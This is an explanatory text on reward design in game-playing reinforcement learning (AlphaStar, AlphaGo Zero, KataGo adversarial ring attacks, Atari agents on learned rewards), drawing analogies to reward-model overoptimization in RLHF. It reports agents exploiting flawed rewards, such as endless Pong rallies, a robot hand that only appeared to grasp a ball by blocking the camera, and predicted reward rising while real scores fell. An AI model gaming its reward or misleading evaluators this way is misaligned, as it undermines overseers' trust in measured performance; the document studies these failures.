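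Berner and colleagues did not test these protections one by one, but they trained a smaller agent on wins and losses alone. On their skill scale, a random player rates 0 and the version that beat the champions rates 254. The agent without bonuses reached 155, well above a hand-written program at about 100, although it learned much more slowly than an agent with bonuses. It played the early game less effectively but learned to coordinate fights late in the game. The bonuses mainly sped up learning, but nobody trained a win-only agent at full scale, so it is unknown whether they also weakened the final program. Berner and colleagues thought the bonuses had probably influenced its style of play.

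### How experts misdesign rewards

The Dota team's success may not be typical. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a simple grid world, choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was significantly different from what they intended.

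Booth and colleagues ran their tests in a task called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner of a small grid and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true measure of success is how many of its 200 steps it spends not hungry. The designer assigns a reward to each of the four combinations of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

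Many experts treated these rewards as ratings of how good each situation was. But the algorithm adds rewards up over time, so sensible ratings can give worse behavior a higher total. Suppose a designer gives 1 for being fed, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. These rewards rank the situations correctly and give credit for drinking as a useful step. But if the food is six steps from the water, an agent that eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water and walks back averages about 0.4 per step, even if it never gets thirsty on the return trip. An agent that stays at the water and never eats averages about 0.7, even though it scores zero on the true measure.

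Trial and error can also lead to what Booth and colleagues call overfitting. A designer who keeps adjusting a reward until one algorithm does well may end up with one that suits only that algorithm or its settings. Of the 30 experts, 68% overfitted their rewards in this way. The researchers also ranked 5,196 reward functions and found that the rankings under different algorithms, learning rates or discount factors were largely uncorrelated. A reward that works well with one learner may therefore fail with another, even on the same task.

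### AlphaStar and human build orders

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, used bonuses for a narrower purpose. Players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies, and the order in which they build things largely determines their strategy. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why an agent has trouble finding new strategies on its own. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries air units, because it has not yet learned to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of well-chosen steps needed to use air units successfully.

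The designers therefore took strategies from human games. They recorded the first 20 buildings and units a player constructed, along with what the player had built or researched by the end of the game. During training they often gave AlphaStar one of these records as an input and added "pseudo-rewards" for following it closely. One pseudo-reward was based on the number of changes needed to turn AlphaStar's build order into the human one. Each type of pseudo-reward was active only 25% of the time. The main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for delay.

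The bonuses for following records of human games could have made AlphaStar copy people at the expense of winning, but the amount it could earn from them was limited. A build order can match the record perfectly only once per game, so AlphaStar could not keep collecting the bonus by repeating the same actions. The records also varied from game to game, and AlphaStar could treat following one as part of the instructions for that game. In its later matches against the public, it received no record and chose its own strategy. In a smaller comparison, agents that already had a penalty for departing from human play improved from a rating of 1,400 to 1,540 when the designers added the human records, enough to win about 69% of games against the version without them.

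### Winning at inhuman speed

Rewarding an agent for winning leaves much less room for this kind of trouble, but it can still miss part of what designers want. In December 2018, an earlier version of AlphaStar beat the professional players TLO and MaNa 5–0 each, and DeepMind showed the matches publicly in January. In its announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind attributed the wins to better strategic decisions rather than faster clicking. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa.

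Irpan (2019) reported that viewers saw AlphaStar reach 900 and sometimes 1,500 actions per minute in short bursts, far above its average. In the fourth game against MaNa, it used a large force of Stalkers, units that can jump short distances, against Immortals, which normally defeat them. It won by controlling the Stalkers so precisely that they wore the Immortals down. DeepMind had limited the agent to 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, with lower limits over longer periods. The game's counter could show a higher rate because it counts some actions several times.

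Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined replays of the MaNa matches and of 15 games between professionals to find out whether AlphaStar's bursts of actions were inhumanly fast. In the second MaNa game, MaNa had the higher five-second peak, 615 actions per minute to AlphaStar's 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in combat, where nearly every action mattered. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat, and Korzekwa found no clear case above 450. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds six times.

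Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but warned that the question was harder to settle than many critics thought. Deciding which actions count as combat takes judgment, and the sample of human games was small. Irpan added that older StarCraft programs used thousands of actions per minute and were far below professional level, so speed alone could not explain the result. DeepMind's main evidence for its own view was that a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map, as people do, was almost as strong in internal tests. Those tests did little to show how much AlphaStar gained from its short bursts of fast actions. Five days after the announcement, the company added a note that these bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

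AlphaStar won without cheating, and its reward correctly recorded the wins. Whether it exploited that reward depends on whether the aim was to win at StarCraft or to win by making better decisions than people. Vinyals and colleagues later wrote that the game was designed around human physical limits and that removing those limits changes the nature of the game. The designers had limited AlphaStar's actions so that it would have to win through better decisions, but the limits were too loose.

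AlphaStar's designers tightened the limits on its actions but still rewarded it for winning. After consulting professional players, they allowed the next version at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, where the old limit had allowed 50 actions. Irpan, in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, had predicted that the existing strategies would falter under a tighter limit but training would eventually find others. The new version reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked human players, although it also trained for much longer than the version that beat MaNa.

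Vinyals and colleagues also trained smaller agents under different speed limits. Agents with much tighter limits played worse, as expected, but so did agents with looser ones. The researchers suggested that the faster agents may have spent their training refining their control of individual units instead of learning a variety of strategies.

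## Value networks corrected by game results

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero caused their designers even less trouble than AlphaStar did with its bursts of fast clicking. Each program trained to win over tens of millions of games, and its measured strength kept rising. Both relied on a value network that, like a reward model, was learned from data and often wrong. The value network's errors did less damage than a reward model's because training kept correcting its predictions using the results of finished games.

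### One training cycle

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned. A single network takes a board position and returns a probability p for each move and a value v between −1 and +1, which predicts the result for the player to move. The network's weights start out random, so its first predictions are useless.

The program uses this network in a search that runs 1,600 simulations before each move. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a possible line of play, taking the move with the highest Q + U at every step. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high p and shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the search doesn't settle on one move too early. When a simulation reaches a position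 that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program includes this value in the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program turns the number of visits to each move into search probabilities, π, and picks its move from these probabilities, which usually favor stronger moves than p does.

The program plays both sides until both pass, one side resigns or the game reaches 722 moves. A scoring routine then applies the rules of Go. Every position in the game gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

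loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the predicted value toward the actual result. If v was 0.9, this term is 0.01 if the player won and 3.61 if the player lost. The second term, summed over the moves a, pulls the network's move probabilities toward the search's probabilities. The third penalizes large weights. The updated network then guides the next games, which supply new results.

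In each round, the best version so far played 25,000 games, and training used positions from the latest 500,000 games. A new version took over only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games. For AlphaZero, Silver, Hubert and colleagues dropped that test and updated one network continually (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). In both programs, the network learned from positions it had recently helped to reach.

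Resignation was a weak point in this design. When a program resigns, its own value estimate decides the result, so the result can't correct a mistaken estimate. DeepMind therefore turned resignation off in 10% of AlphaGo Zero's games and used them to set the resignation threshold, so that the program could have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned.

### How results correct the value network

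David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver* episode (2020) that in about one game in five the original AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, misjudging the position for tens of moves. He therefore predicted that it would beat Lee Sedol 4–1, which it did. In the game it lost, its estimate of its chances was high until Lee found a brilliant sequence, then collapsed. In the fifth game the team was convinced that AlphaGo was deluded again, but its estimate was right and it won.

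Silver thought the way to remove delusions was more reinforcement learning. If the program plays on from a position it has rated as winning and then loses, training can lower that rating.

Suppose a position has a true value of 0.3, which means that the player to move wins 65% of the time and loses 35%. The network values it at 0.9, as if that player won 95% of the time. Each time the program plays on from there, training moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the result:

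new v = v + 0.1 × (z − v)

A win moves the estimate from 0.9 to 0.91 and a loss moves it to 0.71, so the expected estimate after one visit is 0.84. Each further visit removes a tenth of the remaining error on average, so the expected estimate after n visits is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ. The table compares this with a frozen reward model that overrates a reply by the same amount.

| Visits | Value network (expected estimate) | Frozen reward model |
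|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

Individual estimates would scatter around these averages, by about 0.2 in the long run, because every result is a full win or a full loss. Smaller steps reduce the scatter but correct errors more slowly. AlphaZero's training started with large steps, at a learning rate of 0.2, and cut the rate three times, to 0.0002.

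RLHF trains the policy to give high-scoring replies, so it returns to the overrated reply more often, but the frozen reward model's error stays the same. A game program also tends to choose overvalued positions, but each visit tends to shrink the error. Adding a value network to RLHF would not correct the reward model's error, because the network would learn to predict the reward model's scores, including the wrong ones.

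Underestimates are harder to correct, because a program that wrongly rates a position as lost will avoid it and so get few results from it. AlphaGo Zero's designers countered this by mixing random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the move probabilities at the start of each search. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program also chose moves in proportion to how often the search had visited them, instead of always taking the most visited one.

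The example is simpler than real training in two ways. It treats the position as an entry in a table, whereas a network uses the same weights for every position, so correcting one value can make another less accurate. Silver acknowledged in the interview that fixing one error introduces others. He said self-improvement would certainly lead to perfect play with a table large enough to hold every position, but Go has about 10^170 positions. The "true value" of 0.3 also depends on the opponent, which in self-play is the program itself. If the program plays some kind of position badly from both sides, the results will not show what a better player could do there.

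### Why the search did not chase errors

AlphaZero's search also reduced the effect of errors that training had not yet removed. Traditional chess programs use alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side picks the move with the best evaluation. Silver and colleagues point out that this method carries the largest errors up to the move the program is choosing. AlphaZero averages the evaluations instead, so errors tend to cancel out.

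If a value network evaluates 100 equally good continuations with independent errors of typically about 0.1, the average evaluation will usually be off by about 0.01, but the highest will be too high by about 0.25. Optimizing a policy against a reward model is closer to picking the highest evaluation, because training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Averaging helps less when similar positions share the same error, which may be why AlphaGo's delusions could last for tens of moves.

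Many researchers were surprised that AlphaGo Zero's training was so stable, because agents that learn from self-play often cycle through the same strategies or forget earlier skills. Answering questions on Reddit in 2017, David Silver credited the search, which finds much better moves than the network does alone. The network is then trained to copy those moves. In the same thread, Thomas Anthony, who had developed a very similar algorithm, explained that without search, a network may learn to steer toward a position only because its opponent plays badly there, and learn only later that the position isn't good. A search that looks ahead to that position can find the opponent's better replies before the network learns to aim for it.

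Anthony had also tested another possible reason for AlphaGo Zero's steady training, which was that it replaced only 5% of its stored games in each round. His own program remained stable even when he replaced all its data every round.

### What the training records show

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. The program's strength rose smoothly, without the oscillations or forgetting that earlier research had suggested, and after 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The program from this run had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the Lee Sedol version, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. It also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver said the team saw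 no sign of AlphaGo Zero's improvement slowing.

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps in each of three games. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after 300,000 steps, and Elmo, a leading shogi program, after 110,000. In 100-game matches at the end of training, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses.

These outside opponents matter because a program can get better at beating its own earlier versions without getting better at the game. AlphaZero's wins against Stockfish, which it never played in training, are good evidence that it improved at the game itself. The records also show no sign of overoptimization.

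Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar against people by entering three stages of the program in StarCraft II's public matchmaking system under anonymous accounts. After imitation learning alone, it had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. It was above 99.5% after 27 days of reinforcement learning and above 99.8% after 44 days, when its ratings with the three playable races ranged from 5,835 to 6,275.

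AlphaStar also learned to predict results with a value network, whose input during training included the opponent's units as well as AlphaStar's own. In a smaller experiment, this extra information raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%, evidently because better predictions of the result helped the agent learn.

### What the records would miss

Ratings average over the opponents a program meets, so a weakness that few opponents look for may not show up in them. The final version of AlphaStar played 30 rated games with each race, or 90 in all. If one opponent in a hundred had known a trick that always beat it, there would have been about a 40% chance that none of the 90 opponents used it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that these tests did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

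Their smaller experiments show that an agent can have a good rating and still lose often to a past version. An agent trained only against its current self rated 1,519, close to the 1,540 of an agent that also trained against past versions. But the agent trained only against its current self won just 46% of its games on average against whichever past version was hardest for it to beat, compared with about 70% for the other agent.

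Berner and colleagues looked for weaknesses in OpenAI Five more directly. After its measured skill had climbed to champion level over ten months, they let the public play against it for four days to see whether inventive or unusual play could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 wins in games that people abandoned. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it, but they won 42 games between them, so at least one team beat it more than once.

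Berner and colleagues trained a second agent from scratch for two months, and it won more than 98% of its games against the version of the first agent that had beaten the world champions. Little in the first agent's steady progress or public record suggested that it could be beaten so often.

An opponent can find a weakness without being better at the game overall. On the podcast AXRP (2020), the researcher Adam Gleave described simulated robots that had learned two-player contests by self-play and still failed in surprising ways against opponents trained to beat them. Researchers later found similar weaknesses in superhuman Go programs. Self-play corrects the value network only on positions that come up in self-play, so an attacker can look for positions that do not.

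### Why there was little to exploit

In Go and chess, the rules determine the result, but the designers still had to make a few choices about scoring. Human Go players settle some questions about the final position by agreement, so AlphaGo Zero trained under Tromp–Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any final position. Its test matches used Chinese rules. AlphaZero's designers counted overlong chess games as draws, so in principle a losing player could have gained by stalling. In both cases, though, the reward was very close to the result the designers cared about, and no learned model affected it except through resignations.

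The programs could also make only legal moves. AlphaZero's chess network assigns probabilities to 4,672 possible moves, but the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero, which leaves about 35 moves in a typical position. None of these can change how the result is recorded. This protection depends on the program that enforces the rules, since the agents that surfed on boxes in hide-and-seek also used only actions that their simulator allowed. The rules of chess are much simpler than a physics engine, so the code that enforces them has fewer places for bugs.

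Each program also faced an opponent that gained from its mistakes. A Go player who relies on an overvalued position tends to lose once the opponent finds the right reply, and in self-play the opponent improves as fast as the player. AlphaStar's designers added some exploiter agents to find weaknesses in the main agents and others to find weaknesses in the whole group. In their smaller experiments, adding both kinds raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

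Finally, the designers wanted programs that won, even if their moves were strange. AlphaGo won its second game against Lee Sedol with the help of a move so unconventional that some experts thought its human operator had made a mistake.

RLHF has none of these protections in full. Its reward is a prediction of what people would prefer. The policy can write any sequence of tokens, and the reward model must score it. A KL penalty discourages unusual replies but does not forbid them. There is no opponent to take advantage of a bad reply that scores well. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted the labelers' choices would measure their approval, and people can approve of a bad answer.

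In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call this kind of reward "human prejudgement", because the person rates an action without seeing what it leads to. They argue that it limits how good an agent can become, since the agent cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. For example, a reward model trained on experts' opinions would probably have given AlphaGo's strange move a low score.

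The Decoder reported that Karpathy expected people's judgments of board positions to mislead a hypothetical AlphaGo trained on them. If predicted human approval replaced the game result z in the loss function, the program could lose repeatedly without lowering the value it assigned to the positions that led to defeat.

### Retraining the reward model

Developers can recover part of the first protection by retraining the reward model on fresh human labels, as Ziegler and colleagues did. If the policy starts to produce a kind of reply that the reward model overrates, labelers will see examples of it, and retraining on their judgments can lower its score. The reward model then resembles a value network, because retraining corrects its errors on the replies the policy now produces.

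Silver and Sutton propose a more ambitious version, in which a neural network would calculate the reward from measurements of the world, such as heart rate and sleep for a user who wanted to get fitter. The user's reported satisfaction would keep adjusting how the network combined these measurements. They argue that a small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning and correct the reward when it went wrong. They also distinguish people who report what happened to them, such as someone who says whether a cake they ate was tasty, from experts who predict it, such as someone who judges the cake from its recipe.

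A report from the person who ate the cake is closer to the result of a game, but many replies can't be tested this way. If a chatbot gives a convincing but wrong answer about history, the user may never find out. New labels then move the reward model's score toward what people believe. In the earlier example, if labelers consistently rated a reply at 0.7 when its true value was 0.3, the model's estimate would settle near 0.7, and more labels of the same kind would not bring it closer to 0.3.

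Human labels are also much scarcer than game results. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours of chess training, and scoring each one by the rules took almost no computation. The InstructGPT team had rankings for 33,000 prompts. A developer who retrains a reward model therefore has to choose which of the policy's replies people will label, and an overrated reply that nobody labels may keep its high score.

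## Attack experiments on superhuman Go programs

One way to find the mistakes that self-play has left in a Go program is to train a second program solely to beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this with KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and learns from self-play much as AlphaZero did. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

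### Training against a frozen opponent

The researchers froze KataGo's network, so it could not learn from its losses. The attacking program, called the adversary, could run the network on any position but had no access to its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has at least this much access.

The adversary started with random weights and learned by AlphaZero's method, with two main changes. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo. Its search also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas AlphaZero's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's. An ordinary search avoids a move that a good reply would refute, but the adversary's search can choose it if KataGo is unlikely to find that reply.

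An untrained adversary would lose almost every game to KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions from KataGo's training history and moved to a later version each time it won more than half its games. They then raised KataGo's search budget in stages, up to 131,072 visits (search simulations) per move.

### A first attack and its patch

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It secured one corner and left stray stones in the territory KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under Tromp–Taylor rules, KataGo got no points for territory that had enemy stones in it. Human players would probably have agreed that the stray stones were dead and given KataGo the win. But KataGo had trained under Tromp–Taylor rules, so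 passing was still a mistake.

Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass while passing might still affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The patch created a smaller weakness, because in some standoffs the player who moves first loses stones and should pass instead. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs.

### The ring

Repeating the attack on the patched program produced an adversary that won in a completely different way. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. This adversary builds a small group and gets KataGo to surround it with a chain of stones that closes into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

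The adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. Against the unpatched version, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, a level at which Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. With so few games, the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

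Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 4.7% as much computation as KataGo, already won 65% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but human amateurs can beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues were looking for this kind of circular result because an adversary that beat everyone might simply have been a better Go player. An adversary that loses to amateurs must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

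### Carrying out the attack by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. By comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone head start against KataGo in a 2026 match and won two games to one, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞.

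Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have used the ring strategy to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The computer adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably in part because it still predicted their replies as if they were KataGo. The weakness is therefore common to many Go programs, but an attacker may have to adapt the strategy to each one.

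KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practice and analyze games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

### Repairs that stopped only the old attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack already under way. By the following May, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

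Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defenses. One alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary, for nine rounds. The other used a different type of neural network from KataGo's. The table shows how often adversaries won with ring attacks.

| Program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
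|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the repairs | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| | | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Trained further again | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | A version that builds bigger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | From the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
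| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Original, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 network had received more than twice as much defensive training as the May 2023 one but still lost 65% of its games at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the newest attacks to the training data. The May 2024 network then lost 56% of its games at 65,536 visits to an adversary that built a larger ring. These adversaries had different amounts of training, so the win rates do not show which version of KataGo was most robust.

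People could still win by hand. According to the project page *Positional adversarial training*, Pelrine failed more than 20 times before beating the December 2023 network at 512 visits with one kind of ring. The larger ring was easier, and Pelrine used it to win at 4,096 visits after two failures.

In the nine-round experiment, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. When it searched with at least 16 visits, it usually learned to beat the adversaries it had already met. Every new adversary still used a ring, but changed its size, its position or the arrangement of stones inside it. Human players find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defenses did not carry over well from one to another. The ninth-round adversary used only 26% as much computation as the KataGo it attacked.

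The rounds did make some attacks harder. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of KataGo's computation to win 81% of games at 512 visits, but it stopped improving when it was winning only 4% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. The main obstacle is the computation needed to find those attacks, which in this experiment was 18 times the amount needed to learn to defend against them.

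### Changing the network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of points on the board. Its creator, David Wu, had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. With twice as many visits, it lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it, so convolution is not the only cause of the weakness.

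Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixed both designs. They took 24 opening positions from the original adversary's games and played each 30 times. The adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%. Both networks had learned from human games instead of self-play. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against either network, which would be a more important test because KataGo's own repairs had also worked well against the original adversary.

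Volunteers are still training KataGo, and the project released stronger networks in March and April 2026. Its public updates do not mention testing these networks against ring attacks.

### Why self-play missed the ring

In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by Tseng and colleagues, KataGo's developer explained that rings are rare in self-play, so the network gets too little data to learn them well. Ring fights also vary widely, and the outcome can depend on the size of the ring, the empty space it encloses and whether the stones inside can survive. What KataGo learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough to these cases. An adversary probably stops searching after it finds one or two of the many gaps, because it can already win.

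The 2022 version of KataGo had trained on about 57 million games, but few of those games had results that could correct its errors about rings. Self-play probably made this worse, because a network that wrongly evaluates a ring as safe is unlikely to attack one when it plays the other side. Tseng and colleagues likewise suspect that facing a single opponent with the same strength and reasoning discourages exploration.

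They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture one, because a rule called superko forbids repeating an earlier board position. An adversary using this attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although it did worse against deeper search. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the superko rule was in force. The version almost never matters in ordinary games, so training had rarely required the network to learn the difference.

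KataGo's steadily rising ratings are weak evidence that it can resist a ring attack, because its networks are rated on games against other KataGo networks, which are unlikely to try one. Similarly, we can infer little from AlphaZero's wins against Stockfish about how it would do against an opponent trained to find its weaknesses.

Self-play has left similar weaknesses in agents for other games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a cooperative game in which an agent scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with an adversarial partner, even though the method kept the partner from simply sabotaging the task. The agent had learned to expect its partner to move around it clockwise. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a fighting game in which agents became harder to exploit when they trained against a varied group of opponents, as AlphaStar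 did. But for each of these agents, a new opponent trained against a frozen copy learned to beat it more than half the time. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

### A frozen opponent and a frozen reward model

KataGo was not exploiting its own reward in these experiments. The adversary's reward was also accurate, since the adversary actually won. Any lesson for language models is therefore drawn by analogy.

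Suppose someone wanted to train a strong Go player and used wins against a frozen KataGo as the proxy reward. The player could reach a 97% win rate and still be too weak to beat an amateur. A language model trained against a frozen reward model is in a similar position. It gets many attempts against a network that cannot learn from them, and it gains as much from the network's errors as from real improvements. Retraining KataGo on the latest attacks would be like updating a reward model with new human labels. If the comparison holds, an update may correct the scores for the kinds of reply that labelers have seen while leaving close variants overrated.

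This comparison requires caution. The adversary started from random play and received no penalty for strange moves, whereas RLHF usually starts from a competent imitation of people and adds a KL penalty. The adversary could also use KataGo's network while planning its moves, but a language model in RLHF typically gets only a score after finishing a reply. Both differences probably made it easier to find weaknesses in KataGo. However, KataGo could defend itself by searching ahead, while an ordinary reward model scores a reply without search.

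The two networks also need different kinds of robustness. A published Go program has to withstand attackers who can keep adapting after its network is frozen. A reward model only has to guide one policy until training ends, and developers can update it during that time. Making a reward model robust may therefore be easier, since Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. But KataGo's updates were based on correct game results, while a reward model's updates depend on people noticing what is wrong with a reply.

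## Experiments that gave game agents a learned reward or simulator

Some researchers have tested the effect of a learned reward by keeping the game but replacing the signal its program computes, either with a reward model or with a learned copy of the whole game. They could still use the real game's score to measure how well the agent was actually doing. These experiments isolate the effect of the learned reward much better than a comparison between Go programs and chatbots, which also differ in many other ways.

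### Agents trained on human comparisons

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks without giving them the score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the one in which better things happened. They made 5,500 comparisons per game and 700 per robot task. A reward model rated every moment of play, and its totals for two clips predicted which one people would prefer.

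The researchers also blacked out the score on the screen so that the reward model could not use it. This was sensible, because *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined a reward model trained on the whole Seaquest screen and found that the score display affected its output most consistently.

With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's score. An agent trained on the score rarely passed a car by chance, but contractors gave credit for any progress toward passing one. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

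In all these runs, the contractors kept judging new clips as the agent changed. Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting every comparison at the start and not updating the reward model afterward. A program that knew the real score made these comparisons, which ruled out human error. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots.

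The researchers attributed this behavior to the reward model having captured only part of the true reward. Suppose it has learned that losing a point is bad but not that winning one is good. An agent that wins 60% of points earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per point under the true reward, but −0.4 under the incomplete one. An endless rally earns zero under both, so it beats playing to win only under the incomplete reward.

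*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains more generally that once feedback stops, the agent keeps exploring and learns whatever behavior the reward model overrates in situations that nobody has judged.

People can also make the reward wrong by misjudging what they see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but instead moved between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. More comparisons of the same video would only have reinforced the mistake. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

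### Nine Atari games and a frozen reward model

A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added an imitation stage, which made the procedure more like the one later used for InstructGPT. The agent first learned to copy an expert's recorded games, then trained on a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons collected throughout the run. In most experiments a program made the comparisons using the game's score. The agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

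The table compares their scores with those of agents that used the same learning algorithm and demonstrations but received the game's own reward.

| Game | Trained on the game's reward | Trained on a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 5,170 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 310 | 85 |
| Enduro | 1,930 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| Pong | 11 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 42,500 | 52,000 |
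| Q*bert | 21,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 12,400 | 500 |

Agents trained on the game's own reward played better in seven games. Ibarz and colleagues cautioned that the test was uneven, because the comparisons covered less than 1% of their agent's play, while the other agents received a reward at every step. A low score also does not prove that an agent exploited its reward. The Seaquest agent never learned to surface for air, partly because the researchers had hidden the end of each game from it. Drowning brought only a small penalty, and staying down gave the agent more time to shoot enemies.

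To look for exploitation, the researchers froze the reward model from their most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though having a finished reward model from the start should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the real score plummeted.

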